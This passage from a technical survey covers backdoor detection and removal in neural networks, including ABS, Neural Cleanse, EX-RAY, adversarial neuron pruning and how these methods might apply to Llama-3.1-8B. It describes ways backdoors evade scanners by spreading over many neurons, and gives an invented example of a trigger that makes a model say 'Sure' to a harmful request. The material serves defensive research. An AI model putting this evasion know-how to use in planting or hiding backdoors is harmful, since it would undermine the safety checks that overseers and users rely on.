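Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for every label. For networks with many labels, Wang and colleagues stop most of the searches early and finish only the promising ones, plus a random sample for comparison. On their network with 1,283 labels, this reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. ABS runs only ten searches, but it has to stimulate every neuron first, which took all but five minutes of the five-hour scan. The time this takes becomes a serious obstacle in language models.

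### Benign features that work like triggers

The deer antlers were an early sign that ABS flags many clean networks. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tested ABS on networks from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams had to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. On networks with patch triggers from the second round, ABS found 254 of the 276 backdoored ones but also flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. In the fourth round, where teams had fewer clean pictures, it flagged 355 of 504 clean networks.

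Liu, Shen and colleagues had set a high maximum trigger size for this test so that ABS would miss few real backdoors. A lower maximum reduces false alarms but makes ABS miss large triggers. The planted patches in the second round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, and with the maximum set to 3,200, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks as backdoored.

Many of these false alarms come from classes that look alike. For example, one clean network distinguishes between two blue octagonal signs that differ only in a small symbol in the middle. A patch resembling one symbol is enough to make the network mistake one sign for the other, and the patch can be as small as a planted trigger.

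The competition also included backdoors that work on only one class. To find these, a scanner has to accept patterns that turn a single class into another, and a clean network is much more likely to have such patterns than ones that work on every class. Liu and colleagues saw this in 2019, when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers that each affected one class. ABS found nine of the ten but also produced a pattern with 100% success for "deer" in benign networks.

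EX-RAY adds a check for such cases. It first finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between real pictures of the two classes, also swap the labels. It then does the same for pictures with and without the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably consists of ordinary features of the target class, and EX-RAY treats the alarm as false.

For the patch triggers in the second round, EX-RAY reduced the false alarms from 218 to 19, but it also reduced the number of backdoored networks found from 254 to 198. In one failure, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in having a red or a white border, so EX-RAY wrongly classified the trigger as an ordinary feature.

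The improvement also appeared on the competition's hidden test networks. The competition scored teams partly by AUC, the probability that a random backdoored network gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding EX-RAY raised ABS's AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the fourth.

For some purposes, these alarms aren't false. In a clean network for ImageNet, a large photo collection, a small patch with the eyes and beak of a junco made the network classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. An attacker could exploit that without altering the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, concludes that such weaknesses make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. It considers trigger reconstruction arguably the most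 successful approach in the competition, especially once the models became larger, although it takes a lot of computation.

### When one neuron is not enough

Liu and colleagues assume that the trigger works on almost any picture, that each target label has only one trigger, and that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label's output. Backdoors that work only on pictures from a single class violate the first assumption. Later researchers have mostly challenged the assumption that one neuron is enough.

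Liu and colleagues themselves trained networks to evade ABS, adding penalties to the training loss that were meant to spread the backdoor over many neurons. They strengthened the penalties until clean accuracy had fallen by about 3%, and the backdoors kept an ASR of 100%. ABS still detected all these networks, but it had to reconstruct triggers for the 40 highest-ranked neurons instead of ten. The penalties had evidently pushed compromised neurons down the ranking, and a defender who didn't expect this might have stopped at ten.

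Veldanda and Garg tested ABS on a backdoor that makes the network output the target label only if the picture contains two particular coloured shapes. ABS failed to detect it. Their explanation is that an attacker can train a network so that the backdoor needs several neurons to be active at once. Raising the activation of any one of them then has little effect, so each looks harmless in the stimulation test.

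ABS was not meant to handle this backdoor, because Liu and colleagues had explicitly excluded combinations of triggers. Stimulating neurons in groups would be a natural extension, but the number of groups grows quickly, and a layer with 1,000 neurons already has 499,500 pairs. The result also comes from a single test, because the version of ABS that Veldanda and Garg used ran only on CIFAR-10 and one architecture. Other defences did no better on the same network. The backdoor's ASR was still 99.6% after fine-pruning and 99.8% after a repair based on Neural Cleanse, even though Veldanda and Garg had given Neural Cleanse the target label.

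The results in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) are more damaging because they involve an ordinary backdoor. The trigger was a small white shape covering 3.5% of the picture, well within the limits that Liu and colleagues had set. Qiu, Ma and colleagues tested two architectures on CIFAR-10 and on road signs, varying the share of training pictures that were poisoned. When 11% were poisoned, every backdoor had an ASR above 99%, but the reconstructed trigger's success rate was below the 88% threshold in the released code and close to the figure for a clean network. Only networks with half their training pictures poisoned gave results like those in the original paper.

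Liu and colleagues used poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% for most of their triggers but reported one figure for all three, and Qiu and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether this was the best case. Liu also warns that the released code works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support every architecture, so part of the disagreement could come from errors introduced when adapting it to other networks.

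Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning changes individual neurons drastically, while lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many. They tested this by planting a backdoor while keeping all the weights close to those of a clean network. They poisoned half the training pictures and the ASR was still above 99%, but ABS could no longer tell the backdoored networks from the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the highest success rate of a reconstructed trigger was 22% for the backdoored ResNet18 and 21% for the clean one. For VGG16, the rates were 56% and 58%. They conclude that the one-neuron assumption rarely holds in practice.

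Neural Cleanse did somewhat better in their tests, but its formula keeps it from ever flagging a backdoor in a network with only two labels. The median of two pattern sizes is halfway between them, so both sizes are equally far from it. That distance is also the median distance, so the anomaly index is always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse also failed on most of the deeper networks that Qiu and colleagues tried.

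Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that a few neurons can be enough to sustain a backdoor even when many others can carry it too. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered pictures than on clean ones. The backdoor still worked when they switched off all but the top 1%. Yet in a road-sign network, they had to prune nearly 30% of the layer's neurons to bring the ASR close to zero, because lower-ranked neurons could also carry the backdoor. A scan like ABS may need to find only one of those neurons, but a defender who wants to remove the backdoor has to deal with the rest as well.

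## Adversarial neuron pruning: looking for neurons sensitive to small weight changes

ABS raises one neuron's activation at a time, so it can miss a backdoor that needs several neurons at once. Wu and Wang instead change every neuron together, scaling each one's weights and bias up or down by a limited percentage. They choose the changes that most harm the network's performance on clean pictures. A backdoored network makes more errors under these changes than a clean one does, and it tends to give clean pictures the target label even without the trigger. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to decide which neurons to remove.

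### Scaling every neuron at once

With x for the neuron's inputs, w for its weights and b for its bias, a perturbed neuron computes:

h = σ((1 + δ) · (w · x) + (1 + ξ) · b)

Here δ is the relative change to the weights and ξ the relative change to the bias. Both must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.4, a neuron's weights can shrink to 60% or grow to 140% of their original size. All the weights of one neuron share the same δ, so the neuron still responds to the same pattern, only more or less strongly.

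The defender looks for the most harmful combination of changes:

max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

In this formula, n is the number of neurons and L is the average loss on the defender's clean pictures. The symbols δ, ξ, w and b now stand for the values of all neurons together, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. The search uses gradient ascent to raise the loss in small steps, and moves any δ or ξ that leaves the allowed range back to the limit.

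Wu and Wang ran this search on three ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor with a small checkerboard as its trigger, and one had an input-aware backdoor, whose trigger differs from picture to picture. At the same budget, the backdoored networks always had higher error rates than the clean one. They misclassified most of those pictures as "airplane", the target label, while the clean network's errors tended towards a different class.

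Poisoning had made "airplane" the largest class in the BadNets training set, with 7,250 pictures against 4,750 for each of the others, which could have explained the drift. To check, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on an equally unbalanced set, using extra pictures of real airplanes, and it was about as robust as the first clean network. A third backdoored network, whose training set was balanced, was more fragile than the clean ones. The sensitivity therefore comes from the backdoor, not the class sizes.

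### Waking dormant neurons

The proposed explanation starts from the same observation as fine-pruning, that compromised neurons are dormant on clean inputs. The right scaling can wake them. Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 3 on a clean picture and its bias is −4. The total is −1, so a ReLU outputs zero. With a budget of 0.4, the search can enlarge the weights and shrink the bias:

1.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−4) = 1.8

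The neuron is now active and pushes the output towards the target label, as it would if the trigger were there.

This can't activate every dormant neuron directly. If the weighted inputs and the bias are both negative, their total stays negative when each is scaled up or down by less than 100%, and only changes in earlier layers can activate the neuron. Gradient ascent also has the same problem as fine-tuning, because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean picture has a gradient of zero. Starting from random perturbations probably helps, because they may push some of these neurons above zero before the search computes its first gradient.

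Fine-pruning may keep a compromised neuron that is weakly active on clean pictures rather than silent. If that neuron forces the target label when strongly active, the perturbation search can still expose it.

### Learning which neurons to prune

ANP gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then looks for masks that keep the network accurate both normally and under the worst perturbation:

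min over m in [0, 1]ⁿ of { α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

The list m contains all the masks, and α sets how much ordinary accuracy counts relative to robustness. Wu and Wang use α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. Because δ is added to the mask, the search can increase an unmasked neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original size, but it can restore a fully masked neuron's weights to only 0.4 times. Lowering a compromised neuron's mask therefore makes the neuron harder to activate. The method is less likely to prune a useful neuron, because lowering its mask raises the ordinary loss.

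Solving the inner maximization fully at every step would be slow, so the algorithm approximates it:

1. Set every mask to 1.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean pictures.
3. Draw a random δ and ξ for each neuron from the range −ε to ε.
4. Move each δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the allowed range.
5. With these perturbations fixed, adjust the masks by one step of gradient descent on the whole objective and clip them to between 0 and 1.
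6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for 2,000 rounds in total.
7. Prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restore the others to their original weights.

Pruning sets a neuron's weights to zero but leaves its bias, because removing the bias too could further reduce clean accuracy. There is no fine-tuning afterwards. The method learns only one mask per neuron, which helps explain why it needs few pictures.

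Many networks, including ResNet-18, use batch normalization. It shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance, then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. If the search multiplied a channel's weights and bias by 1.4, normalization would cancel the change. In these networks, ANP therefore perturbs γ and β instead, and adapts the masks similarly.

### Results with 500 clean pictures

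Wu and Wang tested ANP on ResNet-18 networks with six backdoors and reran fine-pruning on the same networks. Both methods had 500 clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The blended trigger is a noise pattern mixed faintly into the whole picture. In the two clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong. The table shows the average ASR over five runs:

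| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets checkerboard | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, one target label | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, each class moves up by one | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
| Clean-label, patches in the corners | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| Clean-label, wave pattern | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |
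| Average fall in ASR | – | 76.3 points | 96.4 points |
| Average fall in clean accuracy | – | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |

Fine-tuning alone, at the higher of two learning rates, reduced ASR by an average of 94.6 points, close to ANP's reduction, but it also reduced accuracy by 7.0 points.

Fine-pruning failed on the blended trigger largely because it had too little clean data. With 5,000 clean pictures, it reduced that backdoor's ASR to 0.4%, although accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.3%. With 50 pictures, the ASR stayed at 99.95%. ANP, using the same 50 pictures, reduced the ASR to 5.7% or less on all six backdoors and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. ANP's advantage over fine-pruning is therefore largest when clean data is scarce.

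Which layer a defender prunes can matter more than how many neurons they remove. In a handwritten-digit classifier with two convolutional layers, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer reduced the ASR to 0.43%. When Wu and Wang restricted ANP to the fully connected layer, it pruned 150 of the layer's 512 neurons, but the ASR was still 4.42% and accuracy fell by about seven points.

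### Clean networks are sensitive too

A clean network also makes errors when the search perturbs it, but fewer than a backdoored one. It has sensitive neurons too, and ANP may prune some of them. Like fine-pruning, ANP does not determine whether the network had a backdoor. The difference in error rates might serve as a detection score, but the experiments compared only five networks, too few to set a threshold.

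Ordinary neurons can also be sensitive, which makes removal harder. Sensitivity separates compromised neurons from ordinary ones only when the perturbation is neither too weak nor too strong. Step 4 takes a single step towards the worst perturbation. On the blended backdoor at ε = 0.4, taking ten steps instead increased the number of pruned neurons from 233 to 296, yet the ASR rose from 0.5% to 31%. Wu and Wang explain that a strong perturbation makes too many neurons look suspicious, so the method can't pick out the compromised ones. At ε = 0.1, a single step was too weak and left an ASR of 65%, while ten steps brought it down to 0.9%.

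Wu and Wang suggest that defenders who can't measure the ASR find that range by planting a known backdoor in a separate network, tuning ANP on it and reusing the settings. The best value of α was similar across the three attacks they compared, which supports reusing it. The budget depends more on the architecture. A budget of 0.4 was too large for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, so they had to halve it.

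### Other ways to rank neurons

Researchers have tried several other scores for finding compromised neurons in image classifiers:

| Score | What it measures | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | How high activations in the last convolutional layer rise when a trigger is present | Clean pictures and a reconstructed trigger |
| Channel Lipschitz bound | How much a change in the picture could change the channel's output | None |
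| Weight magnitude | Whether a filter's weights are larger than its use on clean pictures explains | A small clean set |
| Reconstructive pruning | Whether a filter helps the network relearn clean pictures after unlearning them | About 500 clean pictures |

The largest activation is the weakest of the four. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that a trigger raises the maximum activation more than measures that combine all the activations. They pruned the neurons with the highest values in a road-sign classifier, using a trigger reconstructed with Neural Cleanse's method. The ASR fell only from 81.6% to 48.4%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

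Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, need nothing but the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A small trigger has to produce a large change in a compromised channel, so that channel's constant should be high. The exact value is hard to compute, but it has an upper bound:

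bound for channel k in layer l = ‖wₖ‖ × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

The first factor is the size of the channel's own weights, and each s is the most that an earlier layer can stretch any input. Channels in the same layer share all the s factors, so the defender only has to compare the sizes of the channels' own weights. Zheng and colleagues prune a channel if its value is more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. This took under three seconds on an ordinary processor and reduced the average ASR on seven CIFAR-10 backdoors from 98.7% to 2.8%, while lowering accuracy by 0.7 points. Unlike ANP, which measures how a change in the neuron affects the output, this score measures how a change in the picture can affect the neuron.

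Their comparison with ANP needs some caution, because three of the seven ANP results are identical to those for another defence, which looks like a copying error. In one of the other four, a BadNets backdoor that shifts every class label up by one still had an attack success rate of 86% after ANP.

A closely related approach uses the size of a filter's weights. Training usually shrinks weights that contribute little, so a filter's size tends to reflect its importance. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that filters carrying a backdoor are mostly larger than their effect on clean accuracy would predict, because they contain extra weights for the trigger. They also found filters that served both the backdoor and normal classification. Some advanced attacks produce small backdoor filters that look unused, so the method first trains the network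 to do badly on clean images, which shrinks the ordinary neurons and makes the backdoor neurons easier to spot.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had already used that kind of unlearning in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. They train all the weights to increase the error on clean pictures until the network does no better than chance, which leaves the backdoor mostly intact. They then freeze those weights and learn one mask per filter to recover clean accuracy. Filters that end up with low masks are suspect, and the defender prunes them from the original network. The unlearned network also tends to give every clean picture the attacker's target label, which lets the defender identify that label.

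On 12 backdoors in CIFAR-10, reconstructive pruning left an average ASR of 5.0%, compared with 14.3% for ANP and 56.5% for fine-pruning. ANP's worst result was 74.8%, on an attack that makes the features of triggered pictures overlap with those of clean ones. Li and colleagues suspect that ANP's perturbation can't locate compromised neurons when the backdoor and the normal task are so entangled.

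### Newer tests across attacks and architectures

These rankings have not held up well in wider tests. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, compared defences in 288 settings that combined eight attacks, four convolutional architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They used the shared code of *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark with results for 11,492 pairings of an attack and a defence. The median ASR after each defence was:

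| Clean pictures per class | Fine-pruning | ANP | Reconstructive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5% | 51.4% | 71.1% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 25.2% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 12.4% | 16.7% | 80.6% |

Fine-pruning, the oldest of the three methods, did best in every row, and reconstructive pruning did worst, although it had done best in its own paper. The settings probably explain much of this. Li and colleagues had varied the length of unlearning with the attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They also warned that their method struggles with poisoning rates of 1% or less and with the EfficientNet architecture, and the 288 settings include both. ANP's median loss of accuracy was zero, so it may often have pruned too little.

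Dunnett and colleagues propose a method that learns a pair of masks. One should remove the backdoor, and its inverse should remove clean behaviour and keep the backdoor. Its median ASR was between 4% and 6%, but the method reduced accuracy more than the three older ones did.

The usual measure of clean accuracy can also make a repair look better than it is. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) used a fine-tuning method to repair a network with 100 classes. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but one class lost 24 to 26 points. A 25-point loss in one of 100 classes lowers the average by only a quarter of a point, and gains in other classes can hide it. A pruning rule that stops when average accuracy drops would miss such a loss.

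### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens, with attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream. An extra token collects information from the patches, and the network bases its prediction on that token. Defences designed for convolutional networks often work less well on vision transformers. In tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, one defence reduced the ASR to about 7% in a convolutional network but only to about 51% in a vision transformer.

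Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, argue that searching for a set of compromised neurons makes less sense in this architecture, because features in the residual stream need not line up with its individual coordinates. They looked for a direction instead. Knowing the trigger, they subtracted the activations on clean pictures from those on the same pictures with the trigger, and averaged the differences. With r for this direction, scaled to length one, they changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

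W_new = W − r rᵀ W

After this change, the matrix's output has no component along r. Across 33 backdoored networks, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one failure was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. A single direction was therefore enough to control nearly all of these backdoors, but a real defender doesn't have the trigger needed to compute it.

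The channel Lipschitz score doesn't carry over directly either, because it depends on the structure of convolutional layers. Karayalçin and colleagues replace it with a check of whether the early layers contribute unusually strongly to the direction that the final layer uses for one particular class. The check needs no data and takes about a minute per network. It easily detected two attacks with faint triggers that cover the whole picture, but it failed completely on patch triggers, the simplest kind.

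Pruning individual coordinates can still work against some backdoors. Dunnett and colleagues applied their paired masks to the coordinates of vision transformers trained on road signs. The median ASR was at most 7% for BadNets and close to zero for an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours in the picture. For the input-aware backdoor, it stayed between 67% and 73%, even with 100 clean pictures per class. Dormancy is no more reliable for choosing which neurons to prune in these networks. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor built from neurons that are highly active on clean pictures, and its ASR stayed above 90% after fine-pruning of the MLP neurons in all 12 layers.

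## What changes when the same tests are applied to a transformer

Fine-pruning, ABS and ANP each rely on a claim about single neurons in image classifiers. To see how much carries over to language models, this section works through how their tests would apply to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta chosen because researchers have studied its neurons closely. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each token position. It outputs a score, or logit, for each of about 128,000 tokens, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

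### Dormancy without exact zeros

A neuron's activation in this model is a gate times a second factor, and the gating function is SiLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Unlike ReLU, SiLU is never exactly zero for a negative total: it gives −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.03 at z = −5. A nearly closed gate can still matter if the other factor is large, since −0.1 times 20 is −2. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that strong activations can also have either sign, so the same neuron may add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. The plain average that fine-pruning uses could then be near zero for a neuron that is often active. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) avoids this by averaging absolute values.

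The smooth gate also weakens one argument for pruning before fine-tuning, which is that fine-tuning can't change a silent ReLU neuron. SiLU has a slope of about −0.027 at z = −5, so fine-tuning can change the neuron, though slowly. At z = −10 the slope is only −0.0004, and the neuron is almost as well protected from fine-tuning as a silent ReLU neuron.

The number of silent neurons in a clean language model depends heavily on the model's design. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, an older family of models that use ReLU, and counted the neurons that never activated. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons were silent. The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network.

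Gated models look very different. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a neuron as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data, or at exactly zero for ReLU. They checked three layers of each model:

| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
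| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A layer the size of Llama-3.1-8B's would have about 3,350 dead neurons at OPT's rate and seven at Llama-2's. The figures for gated models are approximate because Singh and Sajjad measured only the output of the activation function, which is one of the two factors multiplied together in a gated neuron. Training also affects how many neurons are inactive. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) added a penalty that favours zero activations, and at the recommended strength more than 30% of neurons stayed inactive through a training step of about a million tokens.

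### Neurons that are silent for ordinary reasons

The low figures for gated models don't necessarily make dormancy a better test, even though a silent neuron would stand out. Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their average activation, and a neuron can have a low average without being dead. For example, a neuron that reaches 5 on one token in a thousand and is otherwise silent averages 0.005.

Voita and colleagues found many neurons like this. They call a neuron a token detector if it activates almost only on one to five tokens, and almost always when one of them appears. The largest OPT model has 5,351 of them. One responds to "weather" and its variants, another to "school". Other neurons depend on position and activate only near the start of a text, regardless of its content.

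A defender would expect a word trigger to produce a neuron that activates only on one word. But if the clean sample doesn't contain the word "weather", an ordinary detector for that word looks the same as a compromised neuron. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they counted as dead may be detectors for patterns too rare to appear in their 20 million tokens.

Suppose that one neuron in a thousand in Llama-3.1-8B is silent on the defender's sample for ordinary reasons, and that a backdoor uses ten other silent neurons. The defender's list of silent neurons then has about 469 entries, of which 2% are compromised and the rest are false alarms. A clean model gives a list of about 459, so the length of the list is almost no help in telling whether there is a backdoor. Pruning the whole list would remove the backdoor, but also whatever the other neurons do on rare words, and a benchmark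 of common tasks might not detect that loss.

A defender could instead call a neuron dormant if switching it off hardly changes the model's predictions. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) applied this definition to the last MLP layer of two current gated models, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, and found 128 neurons in each that they could suppress together with almost no change on ordinary inputs. The average KL divergence between the predictions with and without suppression stayed below 0.001, which means that on average no more than about 2% of the probability moved from some tokens to others. These were unmodified public models, so a large group of neurons with almost no effect on ordinary inputs is normal even where hardly any neuron is dead.

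### One neuron pushes many tokens

ABS scores each neuron by the gap between the two labels it raises most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest equivalent of a label is an output token. Measuring the elevations isn't hard, because a single run of the model gives all 128,000 logits, but the gap means much less than it does in an image classifier.

Many tokens are near-duplicates. "School", "school" and "schools" are separate tokens, as are versions with and without a leading space. A neuron that promotes an idea will usually raise several of them together. Voita and colleagues compared the output vectors of some token detectors with the vocabulary, which shows roughly how much each neuron promotes each token. The weather detector's highest values were 0.11 for "patterns", 0.10 for "conditions" and 0.10 for "pattern". The top two differ by only 0.01, although the neuron has a clear and narrow meaning.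 A compromised neuron that makes the model start its answer with "Sure" would probably also raise " Sure" and "sure", and get a low score for the same reason.

A defender could merge such variants into groups, but that doesn't help with polysemantic neurons, which push unrelated tokens. In the following invented example, a backdoor is spread over four of them. The model is about to refuse a harmful request, and the attacker wants it to start with "Sure". On the clean prompt, the logit is 10 for "I" (as in "I can't help"), 4 for "Sure" and 0 for everything else. Each unit of activation in any of the four neurons adds 1 to "Sure" and 2 to an unrelated word, which is different for each neuron:

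| Activations | "I" | "Sure" | Unrelated word of neuron A | Unrelated words of B, C and D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | "I" |
| All four at 3, as with the trigger | 10 | 16 | 6 | 6 each | "Sure" |
| Only A at 3 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 | "I" |
| Only A at 12 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 0 | A's unrelated word |

With the trigger, the four small pushes towards "Sure" add up, while the unrelated words stay lower. Stimulating one neuron can't reproduce this at any level. Below an activation of 4, "Sure" stays below 8 and "I" is highest. From 4 upwards, the neuron's unrelated word is at least as high as "Sure", and when "Sure" passes "I", the unrelated word is already well above both. At 12, ABS would give neuron A a high score, but for the wrong word. It would identify a different wrong word for each of the other three neurons, so nothing would suggest that the four belong together.

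Raising any two of the neurons to values above 3 would make "Sure" the top prediction, so scanning pairs of neurons would find this backdoor if the defender had enough compute.

### How widely Llama spreads a behaviour

The example assumes that the model spreads a behaviour over several neurons. The best evidence on whether Llama-3.1-8B does this comes from a study of subject-verb agreement. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make the model continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is".

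They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits, then set all but the highest-scoring MLP neurons to their average activations. With about 200 neurons left alone, counting a neuron separately at each token position, the model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged. When they instead set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared.

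This is less discouraging for neuron-level methods than one would expect from the theory of superposition. Two hundred neurons are about 0.04% of the model's total, and Arora and colleagues found that they described the behaviour about as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate overlapping features. In a harder task, the model has to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for single steps of this task and could change the answer by changing them. Forcing neurons can therefore steer this model, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

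The number of neurons involved is still a problem for ABS. If a backdoor resembles subject-verb agreement, it involves many neurons, and these results don't suggest that any one of them could produce the behaviour alone. A backdoor may be concentrated in fewer neurons than grammar is, but these results don't show whether it is.

Stimulation could also miss information that the model represents by the absence of a feature. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed "plural" features from the nouns in phrases such as "the men in the park", the model switched to singular verbs. Changing the "singular" features had less effect. They conclude that the small model they mainly studied represents a singular noun largely by not marking it as plural, and report similar results for Llama-3.1-8B. If a trigger worked by removing a feature, such as one that leads to refusal, a tester who only raised activations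 wouldn't reproduce its effect. Gated neurons can take negative values, so a scan should cover both sides of zero, which ABS didn't have to do for ReLU networks.

### Why testers can't stimulate the residual stream directly

Because behaviour is spread over many MLP neurons, a tester might prefer to stimulate the residual stream, where all their outputs add up. It has only 4,096 numbers per position, so there would be far fewer candidates, but each number may have no meaning on its own.

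Every component takes its input from the stream through dot products and adds a vector back. Suppose someone rotates the stream with a matrix R and rotates every weight vector that interacts with it in the same way. Dot products don't change under rotation:

(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

The rotated model therefore gives the same outputs, but all 4,096 numbers are different. Solinsky and Pakhomov illustrate this with a toy system that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0). After a change of coordinates, the same concept becomes (0.5, −3, 2), but the system behaves the same way. Researchers say that such a space has no privileged basis. A tester who forces coordinate 1,207 to a high value is testing a direction that depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

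MLP neurons are different because the gate applies SiLU to each one separately. Rotating the activations before that step would change the result, so training can favor features that line up with individual neurons. Arora and colleagues measured the effect and found that explaining the same grammar took about 100 times as many numbers from the MLP's output as it did neurons.

A backdoor can still be a single direction in the residual stream that many neurons and attention heads contribute to. Karayalçin and colleagues used the trigger to find such directions in vision transformers. Without a trigger, the tester has no short list of directions to try, because a space with 4,096 dimensions contains infinitely many.

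### Normalization changes what a forced activation does

Llama rescales a copy of the stream before each attention block, before each MLP and before the final output. This step, called RMSNorm, divides every number by the root mean square of all of them:

xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²)

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring some learned scaling, the rescaled vector always has about the same length, √4,096 = 64, so if one part of it grows, the rest has to shrink.

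Suppose the stream has length 10 before the tester forces a neuron, and the neuron's output vector has length 1 and points in an unrelated direction. After normalization, the two parts have these lengths:

| Forced activation | Neuron's contribution | Everything else in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 63.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 64.0 | 0.6 |

In a transformer, a neuron's contribution levels off as the stimulation increases, so it doesn't produce the straight lines that ABS uses to decide where to stop in a ReLU network. Raising the stimulation from 100 to 1,000 barely changes the contribution, but removes most of what was left of the prompt at that position.

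ABS checks whether a suspect neuron raises the same label on every input. This check is less useful in Llama, where almost any neuron may pass if the tester sets its activation to a large enough value, because the next layer then receives nearly the same vector whatever the prompt was. The scan would mostly rank neurons by which tokens their output vectors make more likely. For neurons in the last layer, a defender could work that out from the weights without running the model.

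Limiting the test to the range of activations that occur on clean text would avoid this, but a trigger may drive its neuron well beyond that range, as in the airplane-and-car example. The tester would have to choose a limit without any triggered inputs as a guide.

### Later layers can offset a change

A neuron in layer 10 affects the output through 22 more layers, which may strengthen, ignore or cancel what it adds. Gerstner and Schütze studied neurons' weights by comparing the directions each neuron responds to with the direction of its output vector. Some neurons add more of a direction they respond to, while others, which they call depletion neurons, subtract it, which makes cancelling plausible. Across 12 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening neurons dominated in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended towards depletion.

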